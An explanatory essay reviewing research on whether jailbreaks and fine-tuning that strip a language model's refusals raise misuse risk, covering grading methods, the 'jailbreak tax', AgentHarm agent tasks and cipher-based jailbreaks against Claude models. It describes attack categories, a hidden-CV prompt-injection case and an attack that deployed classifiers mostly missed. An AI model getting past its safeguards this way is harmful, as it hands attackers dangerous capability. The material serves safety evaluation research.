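# Do jailbreaks and fine-tuning create different misuse risks from the unmodified model?

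## What is being compared with what?

Jailbreaking and fine-tuning can both get a language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. A jailbreak is a prompt that a user sends to the model. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train models to refuse some requests because knowledge that is useful in a laboratory or a software company could also help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. A model without its refusals is riskier than the same model with them. How much riskier it is, and whether jailbreaking and fine-tuning carry the same risk, depends on which version of the model it is compared with.

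### Where abilities and refusals come from

A developer builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that this kind of training gives a model various capabilities and tendencies, some of them harmful or unwanted. The developer then trains the network further. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a small set of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer adjusts the main model to produce answers that score well. Refusals come mostly from this later training. Vassilev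 and colleagues add that attackers can target it to "recover or re-enable" harmful capabilities, wording that assumes the capabilities are still in the model.

This picture simplifies where both capabilities and safety measures come from. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. A current model can therefore do some things that its pretrained version cannot. Safety measures can also begin during pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports experiments that did this, in which an earlier start left the models more willing to answer harmless requests. Developers can also filter documents about biological weapons out of the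 pretraining text, which limits what the model knows, whereas refusal training limits what it will answer.

That last difference, between ability and willingness, matters throughout this subject. Willingness here means only the share of requests that a model answers, not an inner wish, and ability means how good its answers are. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measured the two separately in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. To measure willingness, they had a language model generate open-ended harmful questions about biology, chemistry and cyber attacks, and used a second model to discard the ones it classed as safe, which left 1,111. An automated grader then judged whether each response complied or refused. To measure ability, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions that are individually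 harmless but stand in for dangerous knowledge. They counted whichever of the four answer letters the model gave the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it would have written, so even a model that would have refused received a score for knowledge.

In the biology case study, the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests. Versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%, while their accuracy on the knowledge test did not change significantly. This is good evidence that refusal training in these models had suppressed answers without erasing the underlying knowledge. The evidence covers two model families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, with fairly ordinary safeguards. It would not apply to a model whose developer had kept the dangerous material out of pretraining.

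### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the model still refuses other users who make the same request plainly. Companies that host models often add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks harmful ones. A jailbreak may then have to get past both the classifier and the model's own refusals.

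Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, although both work through text. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and these redirect the model against the wishes of its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate has put hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and enforces no boundary between them. The recruiter is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the one trying to get round the developer's rules.

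Many writers use "prompt injection" more loosely, for any bypass that works through the prompt. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes often about the subject, complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaking. He had already objected, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, that the agency misclassified jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. The 2025 edition files it under "direct prompting attacks" instead. But OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, notes that people often treat the two terms as interchangeable and defines jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Another NCSC post describes prompt injection as a user creating an input that makes the model behave in an unintended way, which covers every jailbreak. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*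 (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, lists "prompt injections" among its jailbreak techniques. A comparison of a "prompt-injected" model with a fine-tuned one is therefore about a jailbreak if the user wrote the injected text.

Fine-tuning is any further training that changes a finished model's weights. Most of it is innocent, such as a hospital training a model on its own style of notes. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights are free to download, run and alter. For misuse, the purpose matters more than the technique. Refusal removal changes the weights so that the model stops refusing, without trying to teach it anything new. Capability training is fine-tuning meant to make the model better at a harmful task. A single training run could do both, and checking only whether the model now answers would not show which had happened.

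Abliteration removes refusals without training, by editing the model's weights to suppress an internal feature linked to refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues call this "refusal ablation" and tested it alongside fine-tuning as a second way to strip safeguards.

### Three meanings of "base model"

In the strict sense, a base model is the pretrained model before anyone has trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests. The training diagram in the NIST taxonomy uses the term this way. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) also do so in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the post that accompanied their paper, when they warn that a toolkit built for chat models may need adapting for base models.

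People who ask whether a jailbreak makes a model "more dangerous than the base model" usually use the term loosely to mean the unmodified model, as its developer released it, refusals included. This is the baseline for measuring what an attacker gains from an attack.

The remaining candidate is the helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing. Evaluators use it to find out what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, used a helpful-only variant of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a preliminary experiment on an agentic task, in which the model carries out a series of actions. Dombrowski and colleagues instead use the term for versions they made by removing refusals from finished models. The distinction can matter because, if removing refusals slightly damages a model, a baseline made by the same procedure will have the same damage,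 and comparing the two won't reveal it.

The choice of baseline determines what a comparison measures. Comparing an attacked model with the pretrained model reveals little about misuse, because the difference includes everything the developer's later training added, such as the ordinary skill of following instructions. Comparing it with the unmodified model shows how much more an attacker gets than a user who simply asks. Comparing it with a helpful-only model removes the effect of willingness and shows whether the attack damaged or improved the underlying ability.

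Researchers do not always state which of these baselines they use. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) took harmless mathematics and biology questions, made models refuse them, and then jailbroke the models. Their "base" is the model before they added the refusals. It was free to answer, so it serves as a helpful-only baseline even though nobody built it as one. Zhu and colleagues compare each jailbroken model with the same model, without a jailbreak, on the same science questions. To the extent that the models answer such questions freely, this is also in effect a helpful-only comparison. It can show whether jailbreaking reduces a model's ability, but not how much an attacker gains on a request that the model would have refused.

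### A score that combines the two

A simple formula puts ability and willingness together:

**useful score = share of requests answered × accuracy on those answered**

If both factors come from the same set of requests, the product is exactly the share of all requests that receive a correct answer. The "effective dangerous capabilities" of Dombrowski and colleagues are a product of this kind, and their "safety gap" is the difference in it between a released model and the same model without safeguards. (Their measurements across model sizes belong with the evidence on refusal removal.)

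In a hypothetical example, a helpful-only model answers every request in a test and gets 80% right. The unmodified model has the same knowledge but answers only 5% of the requests.

| Version (invented figures) | Share answered | Accuracy on those answered | Useful score | Against unmodified | Against helpful-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 100% | 80% | 80% | +76 points | – |
| Unmodified | 5% | 80% | 4% | – | −76 points |
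| Jailbroken | 90% | 74% | 66.6% | +62.6 points | −13.4 points |
| Refusals removed | 100% | 78% | 78% | +74 points | −2 points |
| After capability training | 100% | 86% | 86% | +82 points | +6 points |

All three attacks look alike when the resulting models are compared with the unmodified model. Each attack turns a model that is nearly useless to an attacker into one that is right most of the time, and the differences between 62.6, 74 and 82 points seem to be differences of degree. When the comparison is with the developer's helpful-only model, the jailbreak and the refusal removal give access to nearly all of the capability the developer had already built, and only capability training produces a model that can do more.

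Of the 82 points that capability training adds to the unmodified model's score, 76 come from willingness alone, because an unmodified model that stopped refusing would already score 80%. The other six come from new ability, which testing a helpful-only version before release would not have revealed. An evaluator who reported only the total would hide this difference. Of the jailbreak's 13.4-point shortfall, eight points come from requests the model still refuses and 5.4 from weaker answers to the rest. Nikolić and colleagues separate these two effects by measuring accuracy only where the jailbreak got an answer. Their "jailbreak tax", the share of normal accuracy lost, would be 7.5% here.

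Real measurements are rougher than this. Dombrowski and colleagues took their two factors from different sets of questions, because they knew of no benchmark that paired realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. To multiply the factors, they therefore had to assume that a model is about as good at answering dangerous questions as harmless proxy questions. They acknowledge that if it is worse at the dangerous ones, the score overstates the danger. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this problem by forbidding models to answer harmless questions, so the same questions yield both a refusal rate and answers that can be checked, but these are requests that nobody would misuse.

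A response can also be partly an answer and partly a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes training a model to give whatever part of an answer is safe, and reports that outside reviewers preferred the resulting models to ones trained to refuse outright. If such a model responds to a dangerous question with general background but leaves out the dangerous detail, a grader who counts the response as an answer will record high willingness and low accuracy, while one who counts it as a refusal will record low willingness and high accuracy. Multiplying the two scores can give the same result either way, but the graders will disagree about whether the model lacks the ability or withholds it.

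A correct answer also does not by itself show that the model helped. Uplift is how much better someone does at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, and marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond tools already available. An attacker who could have found the same answer by searching the internet gains little from a jailbroken model, however high its score. Nikolić and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, note that researchers often cannot tell whether the attacker could have found it that way. The baseline for uplift is a person with other tools, so comparing one version of the model with another does not measure uplift.

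### The sense in which a jailbreak changes nothing

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and a jailbreak does not, but this doesn't mean, as is often said, that only fine-tuning changes what the model can do. Performance depends on both the weights and the prompt, and a prompt elaborate enough to get round a refusal may also make the question harder to answer well. The invented jailbroken model above has the same weights as the unmodified one, yet gives worse answers than that model could. Dombrowski and colleagues, on the other hand, changed the weights of real models and found that their accuracy on the knowledge test stayed about the same. An evaluator can only find out how well a jailbroken or fine-tuned model performs by testing it.

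## How much ability does a jailbroken model lose?

A jailbreak can get past a model's refusal and still produce a poor answer. Researchers have reported results ranging from no loss of ability to a model that gets nine questions in ten wrong. The range is partly due to real differences between attacks and partly due to how the researchers scored the answers.

### Answers that do not help

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into a language with few speakers. Its inventors had claimed a 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 and had printed the opening of what looked like instructions for a bomb. The full answers that Souly and colleagues got advised the reader to plan the device, gather materials, put it together and test it, but contained nothing useful about explosives. Many researchers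 at the time would have counted these answers as successes because they weren't refusals.

To find out how much this inflates results, Souly and colleagues hired five people to rate how much each response would help a malicious user, which gave them 1,361 labelled responses on a scale from 0 to 1. A grader that merely searched for refusal phrases overrated the responses by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale. A language model that judged only whether the response was a refusal overrated them by 0.35. Their own grader, a language model working from a short rubric, was off by 0.01. It computes

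**score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2**

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1.

Like the useful score, this one combines willingness with quality. But it uses "specific" and "convincing" as proxies for accuracy, so a detailed, confident answer can score highly even if it is wrong. The human labellers were told to check facts with a web search, which was realistic only because Souly and colleagues had chosen questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour. Few people could check an answer about weaponising a pathogen this way.

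Automated graders also disagree with one another. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six graders used repeatedly in jailbreak research on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five of them use a general-purpose language model as judge, and Mu used the same model for all five so that any differences would come from their procedures. On a set of 400 responses that included refusals, JADES, which splits each request into sub-questions and scores them separately, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time. The StrongREJECT rubric agreed 89.5% of the time, and graders that relied on a single verdict from the judge agreed less often.

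Those single-verdict graders did worst on a set of 330 responses that contained no outright refusals. People had judged only 73 of these responses to be successful jailbreaks. The grader from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but a grader that called every response a failure would have agreed 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench grader counted 85 successes, of which 30 were wrong, and missed 18 real ones. Its total is not far from the true 73 because the two kinds of error partly cancel, but more than a third of the responses it counted as successes were actually failures.

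JADES came first on both of Mu's datasets. One was built by the JADES team, which might have favoured their grader, but the other was built by the team behind a rival grader. The labels are imperfect, since the three people who rated each response in the larger dataset did not always agree.

Even a perfect grader could not show how much ability a jailbreak has cost without a helpful-only baseline, as Nikolić and colleagues point out.

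### Two early findings that seem to conflict

Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 forbidden requests. Most of the jailbreaks scored poorly, but this offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker who tried all 37 and kept the best answer to each request would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model.

A low score could mean that the model still refused or that it answered badly. To measure answer quality separately, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which refusals should play no part. In one, they gave the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open-weight model whose developers had trained it not to refuse. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were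 best at stopping ordinary models from refusing tended to worsen the answers most. An earlier version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* had reported large drops in GPT-4's performance on MMLU.

The experiments are good evidence that wrapping a question in a jailbreak can make a model answer it worse. They are weaker evidence for a trade-off, in which jailbreaks that make a model more willing to answer also reduce the quality of its answers more. Souly and colleagues measured willingness by searching for refusal phrases, the method they had found least reliable. If a jailbreak scrambles a request so badly that the model replies with nonsense, the reply will contain no refusal phrases, so the jailbreak will look both very effective at overcoming refusals and very damaging to quality. A few such jailbreaks could create much of the apparent trade-off.

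Later the same year, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) reported almost the opposite in *AgentHarm*. They tested models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as web search and email. They wrote 110 malicious tasks, expanded them into 440 variants, and gave each a harmless version. In one malicious task, the agent has to order a forged passport, while in the harmless version it reports a lost passport to a consulate. The team simulated the tools and graded the agents mostly with fixed checks, such as whether they had called the right tools in the right order, using a language model only for narrow points.

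Every model was tested with the same jailbreak template, adapted from one used on chatbots. The template cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals from 85.2% of the malicious tasks to 16.7%. On the tasks it didn't refuse, the model scored 81.9%, compared with 82.0% on the harmless versions. The table gives this comparison for six of the fifteen models, with the last column calculated from the scores.

| Model, under the jailbreak | Malicious tasks refused | Score on the rest | Score on harmless twins | Share of score lost |
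|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.7% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.5% | 58.1% | 64.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.3% | 69.8% | 79.9% | 12.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% | none (3.6% higher) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.7% | 77.1% | 66.8% | none (15.4% higher) |

Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that jailbroken agents broadly keep their abilities. The losses are small compared with some that other researchers have found, but a loss of 10% or more, as in two of these models, still matters. Claude 3 Opus probably did better on the malicious tasks it accepted because they were easier for it than the average harmless one, not because the jailbreak improved its abilities, so the harmless twins are only a rough baseline.

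The comparison is cleaner for two models that refused almost nothing even without a jailbreak. Mistral Large 2 refused 1.1% of the malicious tasks and GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.8%, so their scores with and without the jailbreak cover almost exactly the same tasks. The jailbreak template barely lowered those scores, from 82.2% to 80.5% for Mistral Large 2 and from 62.2% to 62.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some of what looks like lost ability in other models may be refusal behavior that the jailbreak didn't fully remove. Andriushchenko and colleagues read through GPT-4o's runs and found cases where the model started a malicious task but wrote a respectful message when the task called for an insulting one. Such a message loses points on a checklist just as a mistake would.

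The two studies are compatible. Souly and colleagues found a tendency across 37 jailbreaks, so individual jailbreaks could still reduce ability only slightly, and Andriushchenko and colleagues tested one template that left the wording of the task intact. Their tasks were also fairly easy, as they acknowledge, and being able to do them is not in itself a dangerous ability. A jailbreak that leaves a model able to search for a web page and send an email might still disrupt a long chain of technical reasoning.

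### Forbidding questions with known answers

Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, so they never had to judge a harmful answer. They tested knowledge with 1,000 biology questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. They tested reasoning with 1,000 school math word problems from GSM8K and with competition problems at three levels of difficulty.

They made the models refuse in three ways:

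- **An instruction.** A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed ahead of the conversation, told the model not to answer questions on the subject.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model on questions from the subject paired with refusals.
- **Disguise.** GPT-4o reworded the school problems to be about bombs, drug trafficking or murder, keeping the numbers and the logic, so that a model's own safety training would make it refuse.

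The instruction and the fine-tuning produce artificial refusals, whereas the disguise tests the refusals the model already has. But rewording can itself make a question harder, so Nikolić and colleagues also made equally odd but harmless versions about subjects such as unicorns and potions. Before any refusal or jailbreak was involved, Llama 3.1 405B answered 95.1% of the original school problems correctly but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions.

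The experiments used Llama 3.1 in three sizes (8, 70 and 405 billion parameters) and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with Haiku tested only on the disguised problems. Most of the attempts to make the models refuse worked. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school problems when instructed to refuse them and 95.5% after fine-tuning, and Haiku refused 92.8% of the disguised ones. Learning to refuse one subject did not noticeably reduce the 8B model's performance on others, which suggests that the ability to answer was still there to recover.

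As a formula, the jailbreak tax is

**JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil**

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is its accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions on which the jailbreak succeeded in getting an answer. (At one point Nikolić and colleagues describe success as getting the correct answer, which would make JailUtil 100% by definition. Their formula counts any response other than a refusal, and their results make sense only on that reading.)

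They tested eight kinds of attack. One was fine-tuning, and the rest worked through the prompt: a counter-instruction added to the system prompt, a long series of example answers, automated searches for wording that works, translation, and attacks in which a second language model rewrites the request.

Across all their experiments, Nikolić and colleagues found losses in accuracy ranging from none to 92%. On Llama 3.1 70B with the refusal instruction, the counter-instruction had no effect on accuracy in biology or school mathematics, and the long series of examples had little effect. But one of the rewriting attacks cut the model's accuracy on the school problems by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%.

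These percentages are not quite comparable between subjects, because random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right on a four-option test but almost none on word problems with numerical answers. On the biology questions, where the 70B model started at 79.2%, a model reduced to guessing would show a tax of only about 68%.

How often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answer was. The attack that used a long series of examples preserved accuracy but got an answer to fewer than 20% of the biology questions, so an attacker would have received correct answers to fewer than one in six. Other attacks got answers to most questions but made many of those answers worse. Most jailbreak research counts bypasses, which would rank these attacks in an order that has little to do with how useful they are to an attacker.

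Haiku, the one model with its own safety training intact, lost less ability. The rewriting attacks got past its refusals more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss from any attack was 26%. This experiment is the most realistic but also the hardest to interpret. Nikolić and colleagues say they kept a disguised problem only if the model had solved its unicorn version. That filter should have left a baseline near 100% on the unicorn problems, but they report 56.5% for Haiku. If the filter applied only to the disguised problems, the true loss was larger than 26%.

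Nikolić and colleagues found that more capable models did not cope better with convoluted prompts. For most attacks, the loss of accuracy was about as high across all three sizes of Llama, and on the 405B model only the counter-instruction and the series of examples consistently preserved accuracy. All of these models date from 2024, and Zhu and colleagues have since found that among newer Claude models, the more capable ones lose less accuracy when jailbroken.

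Jailbroken models did not clearly lose more accuracy on harder questions. On the most difficult competition problems, which the 70B model solved 44.5% of the time without a jailbreak, translation and one rewriting attack each removed more than 40% of its accuracy, and the most damaging rewriting attack removed more than 80%. Both rewriting attacks removed an even larger share on school arithmetic. The results fit better with the idea that these attacks interfere with how the model reads the question, which can lower accuracy on easy problems as much as on hard ones. If jailbreaks mainly used up a limited capacity for reasoning, accuracy should have fallen most on the hardest problems.

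### Fine-tuning in the same experiment

Researchers usually study jailbreaks and fine-tuning separately, with different models and tests. Nikolić and colleagues tested both with the same models, artificial refusal, questions and baseline. For fine-tuning, they took the 8B and 70B Llama models that refused questions on a subject and retrained them on ordinary questions and answers from it, so that they answered again.

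Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in biology and school mathematics. It worked whether the refusals came from an instruction or from earlier fine-tuning. On the biology questions, it got answers about as often as the most damaging rewriting attack but lost far less accuracy.

This is rare like-for-like evidence that changing the weights can recover an ability with less damage than some prompts would cause. However, it has a serious weakness as a guide to misuse, because the retraining used correct answers from the same subjects as the test. Those answers may have taught the model a little biology or mathematics, or just how to answer in the expected form, and this could have hidden any damage. Someone seeking dangerous information from a model would seldom have correct answers to train it on, and would need the model less if they did.

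The refusals were also artificial and covered a single subject. A developer's own safety training covers many subjects and may be more entangled with the rest of what the model has learned, so removing it could do more damage. The comparison also doesn't show that fine-tuning always does less damage than a prompt, because the counter-instruction preserved accuracy just as well when the refusal came from an instruction. In these experiments, the attacks that changed the text of the question did the most damage.

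### Why one attack looks both effective and useless

The jailbreak that reduced ability the most uses a second language model to rewrite a request repeatedly until the target model gives a useful response. Souly and colleagues found it among the most effective of the 37 jailbreaks they tested, but in experiments by Nikolić and colleagues, it left a model unable to do school arithmetic. The choice of model can't explain the difference, since both teams tested Llama 3.1 70B.

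Rewriting may have changed the questions. If a rewriter drops a number or condition from a word problem, the original answer becomes wrong, whereas an open-ended request for advice can survive a good deal of rephrasing. To address this, Nikolić and colleagues ran another version of the attack in which they told the rewriter to change only the text around the question. They used the same instruction in a related rewriting attack, but the 70B model still lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and the attack was among those that reduced accuracy most on school mathematics. So altered questions probably don't explain the whole loss, unless the rewriter often ignored the instruction. The elaborate story around a question may also distract the model from it.

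The scoring also differed. Souly and colleagues rewarded responses for being specific and convincing, and told the grader to be generous when in doubt, whereas Nikolić and colleagues compared each answer with the correct one. One of their examples shows how much this can matter, although it comes from a different attack. A jailbroken model worked in detail through a disguised problem about smuggling, but split up the shipments wrongly and got a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. The response is specific, and it would convince anyone who didn't redo the arithmetic. The rewriting attack stops when a judge model rates it successful, and a judge could easily accept a response like this.

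The difference in scoring can account for a large part of the conflict, and altered questions for some of the rest, but neither study measured how much each contributes. To find out, someone would have to keep the original question word for word inside every rewritten prompt and score the same answers by both methods. The cause also matters to an attacker. If the rewriter has changed the question, the attacker can find the mistake by comparing the two versions, then correct it. A plausible error in the model's reasoning is much harder to spot for someone who needed the model's help.

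## Do stronger models lose less when jailbroken?

Zhu and colleagues found that more capable Claude models lost less when jailbroken, but Nikolić and colleagues did not find this trend in the Llama models they tested. If the trend is general, jailbreaks weaken the most capable models least.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks and five Claude models

Zhu and colleagues collected their 28 jailbreaks from published research, expert testers at the UK and US government AI institutes, and Anthropic's bug bounty programme, through which outsiders report weaknesses. Nineteen disguise the request with a cipher or other encoding, and the other nine use role play, planted instructions or strings of odd characters. All 28 are fixed templates, so the researchers could apply each one to any question without having a second model rewrite it.

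The questions came from five multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy mostly tests recall. ProtocolQA covers laboratory procedures, and CloningScenarios covers multi-step work with DNA. The fifth test is a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test.

The five models, from least to most capable, were Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Because Opus 4.6's ordinary scores were well below those Anthropic had published, Zhu and colleagues also ran it at maximum thinking effort, which lets a model reason longer before answering.

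They put every question in ten formats, some prompting the model to answer immediately and others to reason first, and counted only the score from the best format for each jailbreak on each test. They did the same for the unjailbroken models. No format was best in more than 20.2% of cases, so using only one would have made the jailbroken models look weaker than they were. But an attacker would need an answer key to know which format worked best, so the scores are closer to the most a jailbroken model can do than to what a typical attacker would get from it.

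### How much each model lost

The table shows averages across the five tests. Zhu and colleagues report the losses in the first and last rows, and the remaining figures are calculated from the accuracies they report.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under the jailbreaks | Absolute loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 points | 33.1% |
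| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 points | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 points | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 points | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 points | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 points | 7.7% |

Absolute loss is the drop in accuracy in percentage points, and relative loss is that drop as a share of the original accuracy. On the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for example, jailbreaks cut Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 82.2% to 55.1%, an absolute loss of 27.1 points and a relative loss of 33% (27.1 / 82.2).

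Neither measure corrects for guessing, which would score 25% on that test. Correcting for it widens the gap in losses between the weakest and strongest models. Haiku's margin over guessing fell from 57.2 points to 30.1, a loss of 47%, compared with about 3% for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking.

Opus 4.6 barely improved on Opus 4.5 until Zhu and colleagues raised its thinking effort. Part of the trend therefore comes from using more computation when the model runs, rather than from better training.

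About two-thirds of the loss that remained at maximum thinking came from CloningScenarios, where jailbreaks cut accuracy from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average relative loss on the other four tests was 3.5%. CloningScenarios is also probably the least precise of the five tests. Its scores without jailbreaks are all multiples of 1/33, which suggests it had only 33 questions, each worth about three percentage points.

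A model can lose a larger share of its accuracy when jailbroken and still be more useful to an attacker. In the same test, raising Opus 4.6's thinking effort increased its accuracy on CloningScenarios from 75.8% to 97.0% without a jailbreak, and from 62.7% to 73.2% with one. The relative loss grew from 17% to 25%, but the jailbroken model still answered more questions correctly. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking also beat unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests, so an attacker could do better by jailbreaking the newer model than by using the older one, even if the older one answered freely.

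These averages hide large differences between jailbreaks. A few of the ciphers remained difficult for every model. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under one strong automated attack, which Anthropic's deployed classifiers missed at least 92% of the time.

### Reading the disguise

The best-supported explanation for the trend is that weaker models often cannot read a disguised question. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond and found a strong correlation (0.79) between decoding a question and answering it correctly. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The performance loss from jailbreaks without ciphers dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10%, while the loss from complex ciphers fell more gradually.

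A correlation doesn't prove that decoding is the cause, but a model that can't read a question can probably only guess at the answer. Models could guess in these tests because the answer options stayed in plain text. Someone asking a real, open-ended question would offer no options, so the tests may understate the loss in weaker models.

Models from other developers have similar trouble with ciphers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the Llama and Qwen models it tested could decode one simple cipher, and Llama 3.1 8B could not read a common text encoding either. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), worked examples helped models decode simple ciphers, but most models still scored near zero on complex ones.

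*All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, 2025), which Zhu and colleagues cite, found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. A jailbreak that disguises only the question avoids this problem, since the model can decode the question and then reason in ordinary language.

### Harder reasoning or longer prompts?

Zhu and colleagues also suggest that jailbreaks reduce accuracy more when a task requires more reasoning. They estimated how much reasoning a test requires by comparing the unjailbroken models' accuracy when answering immediately with their accuracy in the best format that allowed reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by 24.7 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1.1 points on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Averaged across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0%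 on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.

The other three tests don't fit this explanation as neatly. The table orders all five tests by the number of tokens the median jailbreak added to a question. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Test | Gain from reasoning | Median tokens added | Average relative loss | Loss for Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
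| ProtocolQA | 6.8 points | 1,297 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy | 1.1 points | 1,326 | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 7.5 points | 2,054 | 19.3% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.7 points | 2,226 | 21.8% | 5.5% |
| CloningScenarios | 17.2 points | 15,837 | 24.6% | 24.5% |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, where 1 means they are identical. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between the gain from reasoning and the loss from jailbreaks was 0.90. For Haiku 4.5 it was 0.30, perhaps because Haiku often failed to decode the question and so never started reasoning about it.

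These correlations cover only five tests. Of the 120 ways to order five tests, five give a correlation of at least 0.90, so chance alone would produce one that high about 4% of the time. The three models all took the same tests, so their results don't independently confirm one another. For Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, the figures in the table give a correlation of just 0.6. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive and acknowledge that the tests differ in other ways, including question length.

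The average losses match prompt length better than they match reasoning difficulty. Tests with more added tokens have larger average losses throughout the table, although the first two are nearly tied on both measures. CloningScenarios questions are long, and a cipher makes them far longer. The difference between 21.8% and 12.0% might therefore reflect longer prompts rather than harder reasoning, and five tests are too few to tell which explanation is right. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear increase in loss on harder mathematics.

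The evidence on length is better because it also comes from comparing the 28 jailbreaks with one another. Those that added more tokens tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was strongest on GPQA Diamond, at 0.85, and weakest on CloningScenarios, at 0.41. It held both among jailbreaks with ciphers and among those without. How unlikely the text was under a language model did not predict the loss in accuracy. Still, longer jailbreaks tend to be more elaborate, and Zhu and colleagues use length as a proxy for complexity, so the correlation cannot show that length itself lowers accuracy.

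In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of prompt length more directly, without jailbreaks. They inserted irrelevant text between the information in a problem and the question about it, then checked separately whether the model could recite the original problem word for word. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy still dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the extra text was blank space.

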